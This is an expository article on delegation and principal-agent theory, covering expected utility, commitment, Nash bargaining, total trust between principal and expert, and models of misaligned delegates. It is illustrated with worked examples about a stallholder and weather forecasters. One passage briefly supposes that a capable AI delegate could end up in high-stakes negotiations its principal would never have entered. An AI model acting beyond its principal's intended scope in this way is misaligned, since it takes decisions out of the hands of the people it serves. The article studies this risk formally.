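# Delegation between agents in decision theory: delegative and principal-agent models

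## The basic model of handing a decision to another agent

Delegation means letting someone else make a decision on one's behalf. A patient lets a physician choose a treatment, shareholders let managers run a company, and a passenger lets an autonomous car pick the route. Economists call the party who hands over the decision the principal and the party that makes it the agent, even when the agent is a computer program. In *The Economic Theory of Agency*, Ross (1973) defined an agency relationship as one in which the agent acts for the principal "in a particular domain of decision problems", and he thought that practically every contract contained an element of agency. The theory of delegation covers when a principal gains by handing over a decision and what she can do when she doubts the agent.

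The models come from economics, philosophy and computer science. Thomas Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) dealt with commitment, meaning a binding restriction on one's own later behaviour that others can observe. One way to make a commitment is to hand the decision to an agent who will not give way. In the 1970s economists, Ross among them, began to study how a principal should pay an agent whose actions she cannot monitor. Philosophers started from the question of when one person should defer to another's beliefs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) traces this work from Brian Skyrms and Simon Huttegger, who connected adopting an expert's probabilities with letting the expert decide, to a weaker condition called total trust. Under total trust, a principal who learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least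 some amount comes to expect at least that much herself. *Deference and Delegation*, a series of posts on the web forum LessWrong, builds on the same connection and holds that people should defer to those they would prefer to have decide for them. The most recent work concerns AI delegates. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models machines that act for different people and interact with one another. Another LessWrong series, *Delegative Decision Theory*, gave the subject one of its names and is about what sorts of software people should hand their decisions to.

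### States, options and payoffs

A state is one way the world might turn out, described in as much detail as the decision requires. An option is something the chooser can pick, and in the model it is just a list of payoffs, one for each state. A decision problem is a set of options. The payoffs are utilities. Lopez-Wild explains in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* that a utility function assigns each outcome a number for its value to the decision maker, with higher numbers for more desirable outcomes.

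The chooser does not know the state but has a probability for each. The expected utility of an option is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by the probability of its state:

E[O] = p(s₁)·O(s₁) + p(s₂)·O(s₂) + …

Standard decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility, and most of the delegation literature assumes that principal and agent both choose this way. Herrmann and colleagues concede that real decision-makers rarely do, and that systems built on neural networks may not even have consistent preferences. They keep the assumption as a benchmark, arguing that if delegation is already hard between two transparent and rational parties, it will be harder with an opaque agent.

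Their simplest example has two states and two options. We can illustrate it with a stallholder who must order either umbrellas or sun hats for tomorrow. The day will be wet or dry, and she gives each a probability of one half. The right stock earns her 1 and the wrong stock loses her 1.

| | Wet day | Dry day |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 1 | −1 |
| Sun hats | −1 | 1 |

Umbrellas and sun hats each have an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so she can expect no more than 0 on her own.

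She could instead let a friend place the order. He wants what she wants, and he follows the weather closely, so his beliefs vary with the state. When a wet day is coming, he gives rain a probability of 0.8, so he expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from umbrellas and −0.6 from sun hats, and he orders umbrellas. When a dry day is coming, he gives dry weather a probability of 0.9, so he expects 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 from umbrellas and 0.8 from sun hats, and he orders sun hats. He orders the right goods in both states, so delegating is worth 1 to her, compared with 0 for choosing herself.

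The friend is never certain of the weather, but he will place the right order if his probability is on the correct side of one half. The stallholder can work out the value of handing him the order from her view of how his beliefs track the weather, without knowing what he believes on the day.

### Three ways for it to go wrong

The friend may know too little. Suppose that before a dry day he gives dry weather a probability of only 0.4, instead of the earlier 0.9. He then expects umbrellas to earn 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so he orders them whatever the weather will be. The stallholder earns 1 on wet days and loses 1 on dry ones, which averages 0, the same as she would average by guessing. If he charged her anything, she would be worse off for having asked him.

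He may also want something different from what the stallholder wants, which the literature calls misalignment. Suppose his forecasts are again 0.9 accurate, but an umbrella wholesaler pays him a commission worth 2 to him on every umbrella order. When he forecasts a dry day, he still expects umbrellas to earn the stall −0.8, but his own total for them is −0.8 + 2 = 1.2, against 0.8 for sun hats. He therefore orders umbrellas every time, and the stallholder's expected payoff falls back to 0, even though his forecasts are as good as before. A commission of 1 would not hurt her, because umbrellas would be worth only 0.2 to him on a dry day and he would still order hats. A difference in values harms the principal only if it changes the agent's choice, which happens here when the commission exceeds 1.6.

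The stallholder cannot tell the poor forecaster from the bribed one, because both order umbrellas every day. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, called this problem hidden information. The principal may see what the agent did, but she did not see what the agent saw, so she cannot tell whether it was the best thing to do. He distinguished this from hidden action, where she cannot observe the action itself, such as how much effort an employee makes. The knowledge that makes an agent useful also makes the agent hard to supervise. In Arrow's example of hidden action, patients go to physicians because physicians know more, and for the same reason they cannot check how diligent their physicians have been.

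The remaining problem can arise even when the agent is well informed and loyal. Suppose a rival stall, which had ignored the stallholder while she was guessing, learns that a good forecaster now does her ordering and cuts its prices in response. The price cut costs her 1.5 whatever she stocks. The friend's orders stay the same because both options lose the same amount, but the value of delegating falls from 1 to −0.5, so she would have done better to keep guessing.

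Herrmann and colleagues cover this case with a broader notion called reach, which is the range of options and decision problems that become available when a given party acts. In their example, a highly capable AI system might end up in high-stakes automated negotiations that its principal would never have entered. Reach can also benefit the principal if the agent has access to better opportunities than she does.

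### When the outcome depends on what others choose

Unlike tomorrow's weather, the rival's prices depend on who places the order. Because the rival is also making a choice, a probability for each state no longer fully describes the situation. Game theory covers such cases. A game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to every player for each combination of strategies. A player may also use a mixed strategy, which means picking among actions at random with fixed probabilities.

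A few definitions recur throughout the literature on delegation:

- A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff available, given what the others are doing.
- An action is dominated if some other action pays the player more whatever the others do.
- A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which everyone is playing a best response to everyone else, so that no player can gain by changing course alone.
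- A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how an equilibrium can be bad for everybody in it. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police hold Tanya and Cinque in separate cells on suspicion of robbing a bank. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on minor firearms charges. With 3 for the best result and 0 for the worst, and Tanya's payoff written first, the game looks like this:

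| | Cinque stays silent | Cinque confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Tanya stays silent | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Tanya confesses | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Cinque stays silent, Tanya gets 3 by confessing and 2 by staying silent. If he confesses, she gets 1 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. Silence is therefore a dominated action for her, and by the same reasoning for him, so both confess and get 1. Both confessing is the only Nash equilibrium, although joint silence would be a Pareto improvement. Each player needs to know only the order of their own payoffs to reason this way.

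Researchers disagreed from the start about whether an equilibrium is also a good prediction. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not always defect. Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, replied that play over a hundred rounds does not settle what is rational in a single round.

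Swapping the two lowest payoffs gives a quite different game called Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or keep going. Being the only one to swerve is humiliating, but a crash is worse.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| First driver keeps going | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Neither action is dominated here, because each driver does best to swerve if the other keeps going and to keep going if the other swerves. Exactly one driver swerves in two of the equilibria, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which, with these payoffs, each driver swerves half the time and the cars collide a quarter of the time. Each driver's expected payoff is then 1.5, less than the 2 each would get if both swerved.

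Commitment helps in Chicken. If one driver visibly locks the steering wheel, the other can only swerve and get 1 or crash and get 0, so the other swerves and the first driver gets 3. Committing to a single action doesn't help Tanya. If she commits to silence, Cinque confesses and she gets 0, and if she commits to confessing, he confesses as before. Only a conditional commitment to stay silent if and only if Cinque does would help her.

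### Bargaining and the disagreement point

In many situations the parties can make a binding agreement but have to settle which one. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, described such a situation by the set of all pairs of utilities that two people could reach by agreeing, and the pair they get if they do not cooperate. That pair is now usually called the disagreement point, though Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls it the status quo. Nash assumed that the parties could agree to toss a coin between any two bargains, which makes the set convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line between any two of its members.

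He then laid down conditions for a reasonable outcome. The parties should not settle on a bargain when another would give both of them more. If the situation is perfectly symmetrical, they should gain equally. And if they would settle on some bargain from a large set of possibilities, they should still settle on it when some of the bargains they were not going to choose drop out. The units of each person's utility should make no difference either, since multiplying all of one person's utilities by a positive number leaves that person's preferences as they were. Only one rule meets all of these conditions. Writing u₁ and u₂ for the utilities in a bargain and d₁ and d₂ for those at the disagreement point, the parties choose the bargain that maximises

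(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

among the bargains that leave both of them better off than disagreement.

The proof sets the disagreement point at zero and chooses units so that the bargain with the largest product of utilities is at (1, 1). No available bargain can have utilities that add up to more than 2, because the line from such a bargain to (1, 1) would contain an available point with a product above 1. The set of available bargains therefore fits inside a symmetrical square with one side along the line where the utilities sum to 2. In that square, symmetry and the condition against wasting gains require the solution to be (1, 1). Removing the parts of the square outside the original set doesn't change the solution, so (1, 1) is also the solution for the original set. Roth later showed that the same result holds if the condition against wasting gains is replaced with a requirement that each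 party do better than the status quo.

Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have nine objects between them and no money. In the solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5 by the utilities Nash assigned to the objects, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a higher sum but a product of only 56.

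Suppose two people are dividing 10 units of money and care only about how much they get. If both get nothing without a deal, each takes 5. If the first person would get 4 without a deal and the second nothing, Nash's rule maximises (x − 4) × (10 − x), where x is the first person's share, and the split becomes 7 to 3. The split is also 7 to 3 if, without a deal, the first person would get nothing and the second would lose 4. A bargainer can thus gain as much by making disagreement worse for the other side as by making it better for themselves. Nash assumes that bargainers are fully rational and know each other's preferences. They always reach a deal, so the disagreement payoffs determine the split even though nobody receives them.

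## When a better-informed agent with the same values should decide

The stallholder could see that she gained by letting her friend place one order because she knew which order it would be. But people often hand over decisions before they know what the decisions are, as when they sign a power of attorney. The principal then needs to expect the agent to choose at least as well as she would in every decision problem that might come up. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) works out what she must believe about the agent for this to hold, assuming that the agent chooses by the principal's own payoffs and the two differ only in their beliefs.

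### Adopting the expert's opinions

The standard answer among philosophers is a principle called Reflection: on learning an expert's probabilities, adopt them as your own. Write π for the principal's probabilities and P for the expert's, whatever those turn out to be. Reflection is the condition that

π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A)

for every event A and every set of probabilities ρ that the expert might have. A principal who satisfies it will gladly let the expert decide. Once she knows the expert's probabilities she shares them, so she agrees with the expert's choice as well.

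Reflection fails when experts doubt their own expertise. Suppose the stallholder wants to defer to the expert, meaning the better informed of two forecasters, Vera and Hugh, but does not know which one that is. Vera gives rain a probability of 0.8 and Hugh gives it 0.1. Vera is the expert if the day will be wet, and Hugh is if it will be dry, so Vera is only 80% sure that she is the expert. Under Reflection, the stallholder must adopt all of Vera's opinions on the supposition that she is the expert, including her 0.8 probability that she is the expert. But on that same supposition, the probability that she is the expert must be 1, and no set of probabilities can meet both conditions.

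Dorst and colleagues call an expert modest if she is not certain that she is the expert. Modesty seems an odd reason to stop listening to someone, since the best-informed person in a room may well not know that she is, and evidence can leave it unclear what it supports.

Several philosophers have therefore proposed New Reflection, under which the principal adopts the opinions the expert would have after learning that they were the expert's:

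π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A | P = ρ)

If Vera learned that she was the expert, she would be certain of rain, and the stallholder can be certain of it too on the same supposition. This removes the contradiction, but New Reflection is too weak because it constrains only what the principal thinks of the agent's corrected opinions, and the agent acts on his uncorrected ones. For example, an agent might give rain a probability of 0.2 before every wet day and 0.8 before every dry one. Dorst and colleagues call him an anti-expert. Anyone who knows this pattern and learns that his probability is 0.2 will conclude that the day will be wet. He would conclude the same if he learned it, so the stallholder satisfies New Reflection. But he places his orders without having learned it, so he buys sun hats before wet days and umbrellas before dry ones, and the stallholder loses 1 every time.

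### Trusting the agent's estimates

Dorst and colleagues start from the decision instead. They say a principal values an agent if, in every decision problem, she expects letting him choose to turn out at least as well as any option she could pick herself. They then look for an equivalent condition on her beliefs.

One candidate is a weaker version of Reflection, which says that if the principal learns that the agent gives an event a probability of at least t, the principal gives it at least t too. This allows for modest experts. When the stallholder learns that the expert gives rain a probability of at least 0.8, the stallholder's own probability becomes 1, which meets the condition. Dorst had earlier conjectured that delegation required only a version of this condition extended to conditional probabilities, but he and his colleagues then found a counterexample with the help of a computer.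 In it, the principal gives three states probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. The agent can accept or refuse a gamble that pays 29 in state 1, −3 in state 2 and −13 in state 3.

| True state | Agent's probabilities for states 1, 2, 3 | Agent's expected payoff from the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.6 |

The agent accepts the gamble in every state. The principal trusts the agent about the probability of every event, but she expects the gamble to pay 0.17 × 29 − 0.56 × 3 − 0.27 × 13 = −0.26, so she would rather refuse it.

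The repair is to extend the condition from probabilities to estimates of any quantity, payoffs included. Write E(X) for the agent's expectation of a quantity X and E_π for the principal's. The principal totally trusts the agent if

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every threshold t that she thinks his estimate might reach. In the example, she knows that the agent expects at least 0.3 from the gamble, and she still expects −0.26, so she does not totally trust him. Applying the condition to −X gives its mirror image: if she learns that his estimate is at most t, hers must be at most t.

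Thresholds matter here because the principal should not respond in the same way to some other facts about an expert's opinions. If she learns only that the expert's probability for rain is either 0 or 1, she can sensibly keep her own at one half, even though that is neither 0 nor 1.

Dorst and colleagues proved that, with finitely many states, a principal totally trusts an agent if and only if she values him. Suppose total trust fails, so that when the principal learns the agent expects some quantity X to be at least 10, she expects only 8. Suppose also that the agent must choose for her between X and a sure payment just under 10, close enough that he takes X only when he expects at least 10 from it. When he takes X, she expects 8, and otherwise she gets the sure payment. On average, she expects less from delegating than from always taking the sure payment herself, so she should not delegate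 this decision.

For the converse, suppose that in some decision problem the principal expects more from a fixed option than from delegating. Let S be the payoff from delegating, which in each state is the payoff of whatever the agent would choose there. If the agent never expects the fixed option to beat S, total trust fails, because the principal does expect it to. Otherwise, in some state he expects it to beat S, and there he expects his favourite option to beat S by at least as much. Among the states the principal thinks possible, take the one where the agent expects his favourite option to beat S by the most. Call that option F and the expected advantage m. In any state where he expects F to beat S by at least m, he must choose F, since otherwise his favourite would have an even larger expected advantage. But wherever he chooses F, F and S have the same payoff. A principal who learns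 that the agent expects F to beat S by at least m therefore expects an advantage of 0, and total trust fails. Ties between options need extra work, and Dorst and colleagues describe that part of the proof as "excruciating".

### Which agents pass

The stallholder's original friend passes. Her probability of rain is 0.5, and his is 0.8 before wet days and 0.1 before dry ones. To cover every decision about the weather, take any quantity worth x on a wet day and y on a dry one, with x at least as large as y. His estimate is 0.8x + 0.2y before a wet day and 0.1x + 0.9y before a dry one. If only the higher estimate reaches the threshold, she learns that the day will be wet and expects x, which is at least 0.8x + 0.2y. If both reach it, she learns nothing and expects 0.5x + 0.5y, which is at least 0.1x + 0.9y. The same reasoning applies when y is larger than x, with wet and dry exchanged.

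She can therefore let him decide on bets with quite different stakes. If a bet wins 5 on a wet day and loses 1 on a dry day, she would take it herself, with an expected gain of 2. He would take it only before wet days, which raises her expected gain to 2.5.

The argument relies on her probability of rain, 0.5, lying between his 0.1 and 0.8. The poor forecaster, who gave rain a probability of 0.6 even before dry days, did no worse at ordering the stock than she would have by guessing. But he could still be a bad choice for another decision, because he would accept a bet that wins 1 on a wet day and loses 1.2 on a dry one, from which she expects to lose 0.1.

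Dorst and colleagues generalised this into a two-part test. The principal's probabilities must be a weighted average of the sets of probabilities that the agent might have. Each of those sets must be a weighted average of the probabilities its holder would have on learning that he was the expert and those of the other possible experts. The anti-expert fails the second part. Before a wet day he gives rain a probability of 0.2. He would give it 1 on learning that he was the expert, and the other possible expert gives it 0.8, so no weighted average of the two can be as low as 0.2.

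Some agents fail even though they always consider the true state the most likely. Dorst and colleagues describe one with three states:

| True state | Agent's probabilities for states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 2 | 3/8, 1/2, 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |

If he is offered a gamble that pays 5 in state 1, −1 in state 2 and −10 in state 3, he expects −0.25 from it in state 1, 0.125 in state 2 and −4 in state 3. He therefore accepts it only in state 2, where it loses 1. No principal can totally trust him. If his probabilities in state 2 were 5/16, 1/2 and 3/16 instead, a principal who found the three states equally likely could trust him with every decision.

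### Trust about one question

Few real agents deserve this much trust. People defer to a weather forecaster about rain but not about share prices. Dorst and colleagues call this local deference, and define local total trust by applying the condition only to quantities that depend on the question at hand. With this restriction, the "at least" form no longer implies the "at most" form, so the definition must include both.

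Local trust can leave a gap between expert and listener even if the expert has no doubts about her own expertise. *Local Trust*, a post in the *Deference and Delegation* series, illustrates this with a forecaster called Alice and a listener who believes the following about her:

| Alice's probability of rain | How often she gives it | Chance of rain when she does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
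| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

When Alice announces 75%, the listener moves only to 70%, which violates Reflection. But total trust concerns his probability when he learns only that hers is 75% or higher. She gives such a forecast on 2/5 of all days, and on 3/10 of all days she gives such a forecast and it rains, so his probability becomes 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%. The other thresholds are met by a margin. For instance, if he learns that her probability is 25% or lower, his falls to about 17%.

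The listener can therefore discount the 75% forecast only because Alice is sometimes certain and right. Her 100% forecasts make up exactly 1/15 of all days. If they were any rarer, with the number and accuracy of her 75% forecasts unchanged, his probability on learning that her forecast was "at least 75%" would fall below 75%, and there would be bets he should not let her take.

Suppose a ticket costs 72 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. When Alice thinks the chance of rain is 75%, she buys it and, by the listener's estimate, loses 2 cents on average. When she thinks the chance is 100%, she also buys it and gains 28 cents. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the average gain is 1.2 cents a day. The listener, who starts out thinking the chance is 40%, would never buy the ticket himself. At any other price, he also does at least as well by delegating to Alice as by deciding himself.

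He would do better still if he could hear her forecast and then decide for himself, since he would turn the ticket down at 75%. Delegation is better only when he must hand over the decision before hearing the forecast.

The bets must also depend only on the rain. Suppose someone offers the same ticket, but the sale is cancelled unless Alice's forecast is exactly 75%. She would buy, and the listener would expect to lose. This bet depends on both her forecast and the weather, so local trust about rain does not cover it. If the listener had to trust Alice with such bets too, he could not keep his 70%. For an expert who is certain of her own expertise, total trust about everything is the same as Reflection.

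A principal should sometimes delegate even to an adviser she considers badly underconfident. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, an adviser gives rain a probability of either 0.6 or 0.4, and the principal thinks that it always rains after the first forecast and never after the second. She should still let him decide whether to take any simple bet on rain. When his forecast is 0.6, he would refuse a bet at a price of 0.9 that she would accept if she knew the forecast, but without knowing it she would refuse too.

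### Trust and accuracy

If the agent's beliefs are more accurate than the principal's, that may be a reason for her to delegate, depending on how one measures accuracy. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the distance between the probability he announces and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If he believes that rain has a probability of 0.7, he expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.3 for announcing 1, so he expects to do better by exaggerating. Under a strictly proper score, a forecaster always expects to do best by announcing what he believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, which squares the distance. Under it, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.21 for announcing 0.7 and 0.3 for announcing 1.

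Dorst and colleagues proved that a principal totally trusts an agent about a quantity if and only if she expects his estimate of it to be at least as accurate as hers under every strictly proper score. The result holds for each quantity separately, so it also applies to local experts. Molinari's *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives a shorter proof for total trust about everything and makes it clearer why accuracy and good decisions go together. It uses a score devised by the philosopher Jason Konek, which measures the inaccuracy of a set of beliefs by the gambles they would lead someone to wrongly accept or refuse. The score counts each mistake by the amount at stake and weights each kind of gamble by how much it matters.

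The principal and the agent differ in accuracy only on gambles that one would accept and the other refuse. If the principal totally trusts the agent, she expects to gain from the gambles he accepts and she would refuse, and to avoid losses on those he refuses and she would accept. So she expects him to be at least as accurate as she is, however the gambles are weighted. Molinari showed that if total trust fails for one gamble, it fails for a range of similar ones. A weighting concentrated on that range and its mirror image makes her expect the agent to be less accurate than she is.

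The proof requires freedom to choose the weighting, so a single score is not enough. Dorst and colleagues give an example in which the principal expects the agent to have a better Brier score on every event. Yet if the agent assigns one particular event a probability of 0.9, she assigns it only 0.8, and no higher forecast makes up the difference. She should not let him buy a ticket on that event at 85 cents. Some philosophers hold that the Brier score is the only reasonable measure of accuracy. If they are right, a principal can expect an agent to be more accurate than she is and still have reason not to let him decide. Dorst and colleagues take this as some support for allowing many measures, because they find it intuitive that accuracy justifies delegation. Someone already convinced of the Brier score could give up that intuition instead.

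### How a principal could know

Total trust depends on what the principal believes about the agent, and she may be wrong. *Local Trust* concedes, in a reply to a comment, that describing Alice by how often she is right makes the condition look more objective than it is. Only the listener's own reaction to her forecasts counts. A principal who badly misjudges a fool could totally trust him, and delegating to him would then be reasonable given her beliefs but still go badly.

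For a single question such as rain, she could check her picture against a record of past forecasts, grouping together the forecasts above or below each threshold, but she cannot do this for every quantity that might matter. Herrmann and colleagues think that total trust is rare in practice, and suggest that a principal who faces the same kind of decision many times could learn by trial whether to delegate. In their simulations, a standard algorithm for choosing between uncertain rewards settled on the better policy when the rewards did not vary much. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. It also shows only whether delegating gives better results on average for decisions like those already made, a much weaker condition than total trust.

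One might also object that the theory assumes what it should explain, since it describes the agent as "the expert" from the start. Dorst and colleagues reply that they use "deference" for whatever relation one's opinions should have to those of better-informed people, to the evidence or to objective chances, rather than in its everyday sense. In the mathematics, P can stand for any probabilities that vary with the state, including a fool's, and the principal need not decide beforehand who counts as an expert. But for the same reason, she cannot learn from the theorem why an agent deserves trust. Dorst and colleagues leave that open, and ask what about chances or evidence would guarantee the right structure. For example, total trust requires an expert who is certain of something to be certain that the expert is certain of it.

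At least one kind of agent can be shown to trust its later, better-informed self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) contains a theorem about logical inductors, which are programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as they compute for longer. Roughly, conditional on its later self giving a statement a probability above p, such a program already gives the statement a probability of at least p. The guarantee is approximate and holds only in the long run, but it follows from the program's design rather than from a record of past forecasts.

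## When the agent's values may differ

The results on total trust assume that the agent chooses according to the principal's payoffs, but a principal can rarely be sure of that. The stallholder may suspect, but not know, that an umbrella wholesaler is paying her friend a commission. Herrmann and colleagues allow for such doubts by treating the agent's values like his beliefs. A state now describes the weather, what the agent believes about it and what he wants, and the principal assigns a probability to each combination.

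Suppose she thinks there is a probability c that her friend, who forecasts well, gets a commission of 2 on umbrellas. If he does, he always orders umbrellas and she averages 0. If he doesn't, he orders the right goods and she earns 1. She averages 0 by choosing the goods herself and expects 1 − c from delegating, so she should let him place the order if he charges less than 1 − c.

Herrmann and colleagues contrast their approach with economic models in which the principal knows the agent's bias, but economists have not always assumed this. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) model a designer who does not know whether an AI is aligned, and they cite Wouter Dessein's 2002 work on uncertainty about an agent's preferences.

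### Delegating every decision

When the principal and agent may have different values, the model has to separate outcomes from utilities. An act specifies an outcome for each state, and the principal's utility function u and the agent's utility function V may assign different utilities to the same outcome. As before, the principal values the agent if she is willing to let him make every decision, but he now chooses according to V and she evaluates his choices according to u.

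Small differences in values are enough to break this condition. A commission of 1 did no harm when the friend was choosing between umbrellas and sun hats. But suppose he must choose whether to order nothing or to order umbrellas at a price that guarantees the stall a loss of 0.1. With the commission, he orders the umbrellas. If the stallholder thinks there is a probability c that he gets the commission, she expects to lose 0.1c by delegating this decision, which she could avoid by ordering nothing herself. A smaller commission would cause the same problem in a decision with a smaller loss.

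The general result of Herrmann and colleagues is that, under some assumptions, the principal values the agent if and only if she would agree with his preferences on learning what he believes and wants. More exactly, for every two acts a and b, and every combination of beliefs P and utilities V that the agent might have,

if E_π[u(a) | P, V] > E_π[u(b) | P, V], then E_P[V(a)] > E_P[V(b)].

The first inequality means that the principal would strictly prefer a to b if she learned the agent's beliefs and utilities. The second means that the agent also strictly prefers a to b. It also follows that if the agent thinks one event is more probable than another, the principal must think it at least as probable once she knows his beliefs and values.

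One direction of the proof is short. If the principal and the agent would agree in every case, then whatever the agent turns out to believe and want, his choice is the best one for the principal given those facts. Averaged over all cases, his choices therefore do at least as well as any fixed act.

The other direction needs two main assumptions. Suppose the principal would prefer a on learning that the agent has certain beliefs and values, but an agent with those beliefs and values chooses b. We can then construct two new acts. The first has the outcome of a if the agent has those beliefs and values, and a fixed fallback outcome otherwise. The second does the same with b. The assumption Herrmann and colleagues call richness guarantees that both new acts are available.

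Their other assumption, clarity, is that the agent is certain of his own beliefs and utilities. An agent of the kind described therefore ignores the fallback and chooses the act built from b. Any other agent's choice makes no difference, because both acts then lead to the fallback. The principal expects to lose by delegating this decision, so she does not value the agent. Herrmann and colleagues also assume that an indifferent agent does not always pick the same act. To get the result about probabilities, they assume as well that the principal prefers one guaranteed outcome to another. She and the agent can then compare a bet that gives the better outcome if one event happens with a bet that gives it if another event happens.

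### The rain bet

A principal can accept much more disagreement if she delegates only one kind of decision. For example, Herrmann and colleagues describe an underconfident adviser who, in the principal's view, gives rain a probability of 0.6 before every wet day and 0.4 before every dry one. He shares her values, so they disagree only about the weather. She thinks the two forecasts are equally likely, and someone will offer her a ticket that costs x and pays 1 if it rains.

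| Price x | When the adviser buys | Payoff from delegating | Payoff from deciding herself | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Always | 0.5 − x | 0.5 − x | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Only at 0.6 | 0.5 × (1 − x) | 0.5 − x | 0.5x |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | Only at 0.6 | 0.5 × (1 − x) | 0 | 0.5 × (1 − x) |
| Above 0.6 | Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Delegating is never worse for her than deciding herself, whatever the ticket's price. The gain is largest at a price of 0.5, where she would make nothing on average by buying the ticket without the adviser. The adviser buys it only when it is going to rain, which happens half the time and earns her 0.5, so delegating gains her 0.25 on average.

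They still disagree when the ticket's price is 0.9. She would want to buy it if she knew that his forecast was 0.6, but the disagreement costs her nothing because neither of them buys.

The pattern fits a result in an economics paper, *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024), which studies an agent with a known bias and a private signal that has two possible values. Delegating a choice between two actions strictly benefits the principal only if the principal would choose the same action as the agent after seeing either signal. In the rain bet, this is true only at prices between 0.4 and 0.6.

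The bet also shows what richness adds. Suppose the ticket costs 0.9 and the seller cancels the sale unless the adviser's forecast is 0.6. The principal would now buy the ticket herself. The sale goes through half the time, and whenever it does, it rains and she gains 0.1, so her expected gain is 0.05. The adviser still refuses the ticket when his forecast is 0.6, so by delegating she loses that expected gain. Few people would ever be offered such a ticket, but richness requires the principal to consider it.

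Clarity matters in the same place. The stallholder's original friend gave rain a probability of 0.8 before wet days and 0.1 before dry ones. In the model with only two states, wet and dry, he is not certain of his own beliefs, because before a wet day he gives a probability of 0.2 to the day being dry, in which case his forecast would have been 0.1. If he is offered a ticket at 0.9, with the sale cancelled unless his forecast is 0.8, he buys it because he thinks he can only gain, since the sale will not happen if the day is dry. The stallholder can therefore trust him with every decision about the weather, even though, on learning that his forecast was 0.8, she would disagree with him about an ordinary ticket at 0.9. The theorem does not cover agents who, like him, are uncertain of their own beliefs.

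Herrmann and colleagues think their theorem helps explain why full automation might be unwise even with capable AI systems. The argument is stronger for differences in values than for differences in beliefs. It took an unusual bet about his own forecast to catch the underconfident adviser, whereas a bad umbrella deal, of a kind common in ordinary business, was enough to catch the friend with a commission.

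### Information against misalignment

When the principal does not insist on delegating everything, she can weigh what the agent knows against what he wants. In two examples from Herrmann and colleagues, someone must decide whether to open a box that contains one of several equally likely amounts of money, which may be negative. Leaving it closed pays 0. The principal wants as much money as possible. Before the agent decides, he learns one amount that the box does not contain.

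The first box contains −5, 3 or 8. The agent's payoff from opening it is the principal's payoff plus 4 or minus 3, with equal probability, so he is sometimes too eager and sometimes too reluctant. The second box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225. The agent's utility from this box is the square root of the amount, with a minus sign for losses, so he values the four amounts at −20, 5, 10 and 15.

| Principal's average payoff | First box | Second box |
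|---|---|---|
| She decides herself | 2.00 | 0 |
| An agent with her values decides | 2.33 | 29.17 |
| The actual agent decides | 1.92 | 22.92 |

When deciding alone, the principal always opens the first box and never opens the second. For the first box, the agent's information would be worth 0.33 to her if he shared her values, but the difference in their values reduces this by 0.42, so she should decide for herself. For the second, his information would be worth 29.17 and the difference in values reduces this by only 6.25, so she should delegate.

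That cost comes from a single situation. If the agent learns that the second box does not contain 25, the principal would not want it opened, because the remaining amounts add up to −75. He opens it anyway, because his utilities for those amounts add up to 5. Taking square roots shrinks the large loss more than it shrinks the gains, so he is bolder than she is, which costs her money. Herrmann and colleagues instead describe him as risk-averse and suggest that his caution protects her from the loss of 400. Delegating still benefits her because of what he knows, even though they would disagree after one of the four things he might learn. This shows that Xu's condition does not carry over to agents with more than two possible signals.

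### When the agent meets different problems

So far both parties have faced the same decisions, but an agent with greater reach may face others. Write μ_self(A) for the probability that she would meet decision problem A if she kept control, and μ_delegate(A) for the probability that the agent would meet it. Let M(A) be the most she can expect by choosing in A herself, and W(A) what she expects from the agent's choice, allowing for her uncertainty about his beliefs and values. She should delegate if

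Σ μ_delegate(A) · W(A) ≥ Σ μ_self(A) · M(A).

An agent can thus be the better choice because he decides better or because he faces more favorable decision problems. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, the two parties have the same beliefs and both want money, but the agent can reach two boxes that the principal cannot. Each party is equally likely to face any box within its reach.

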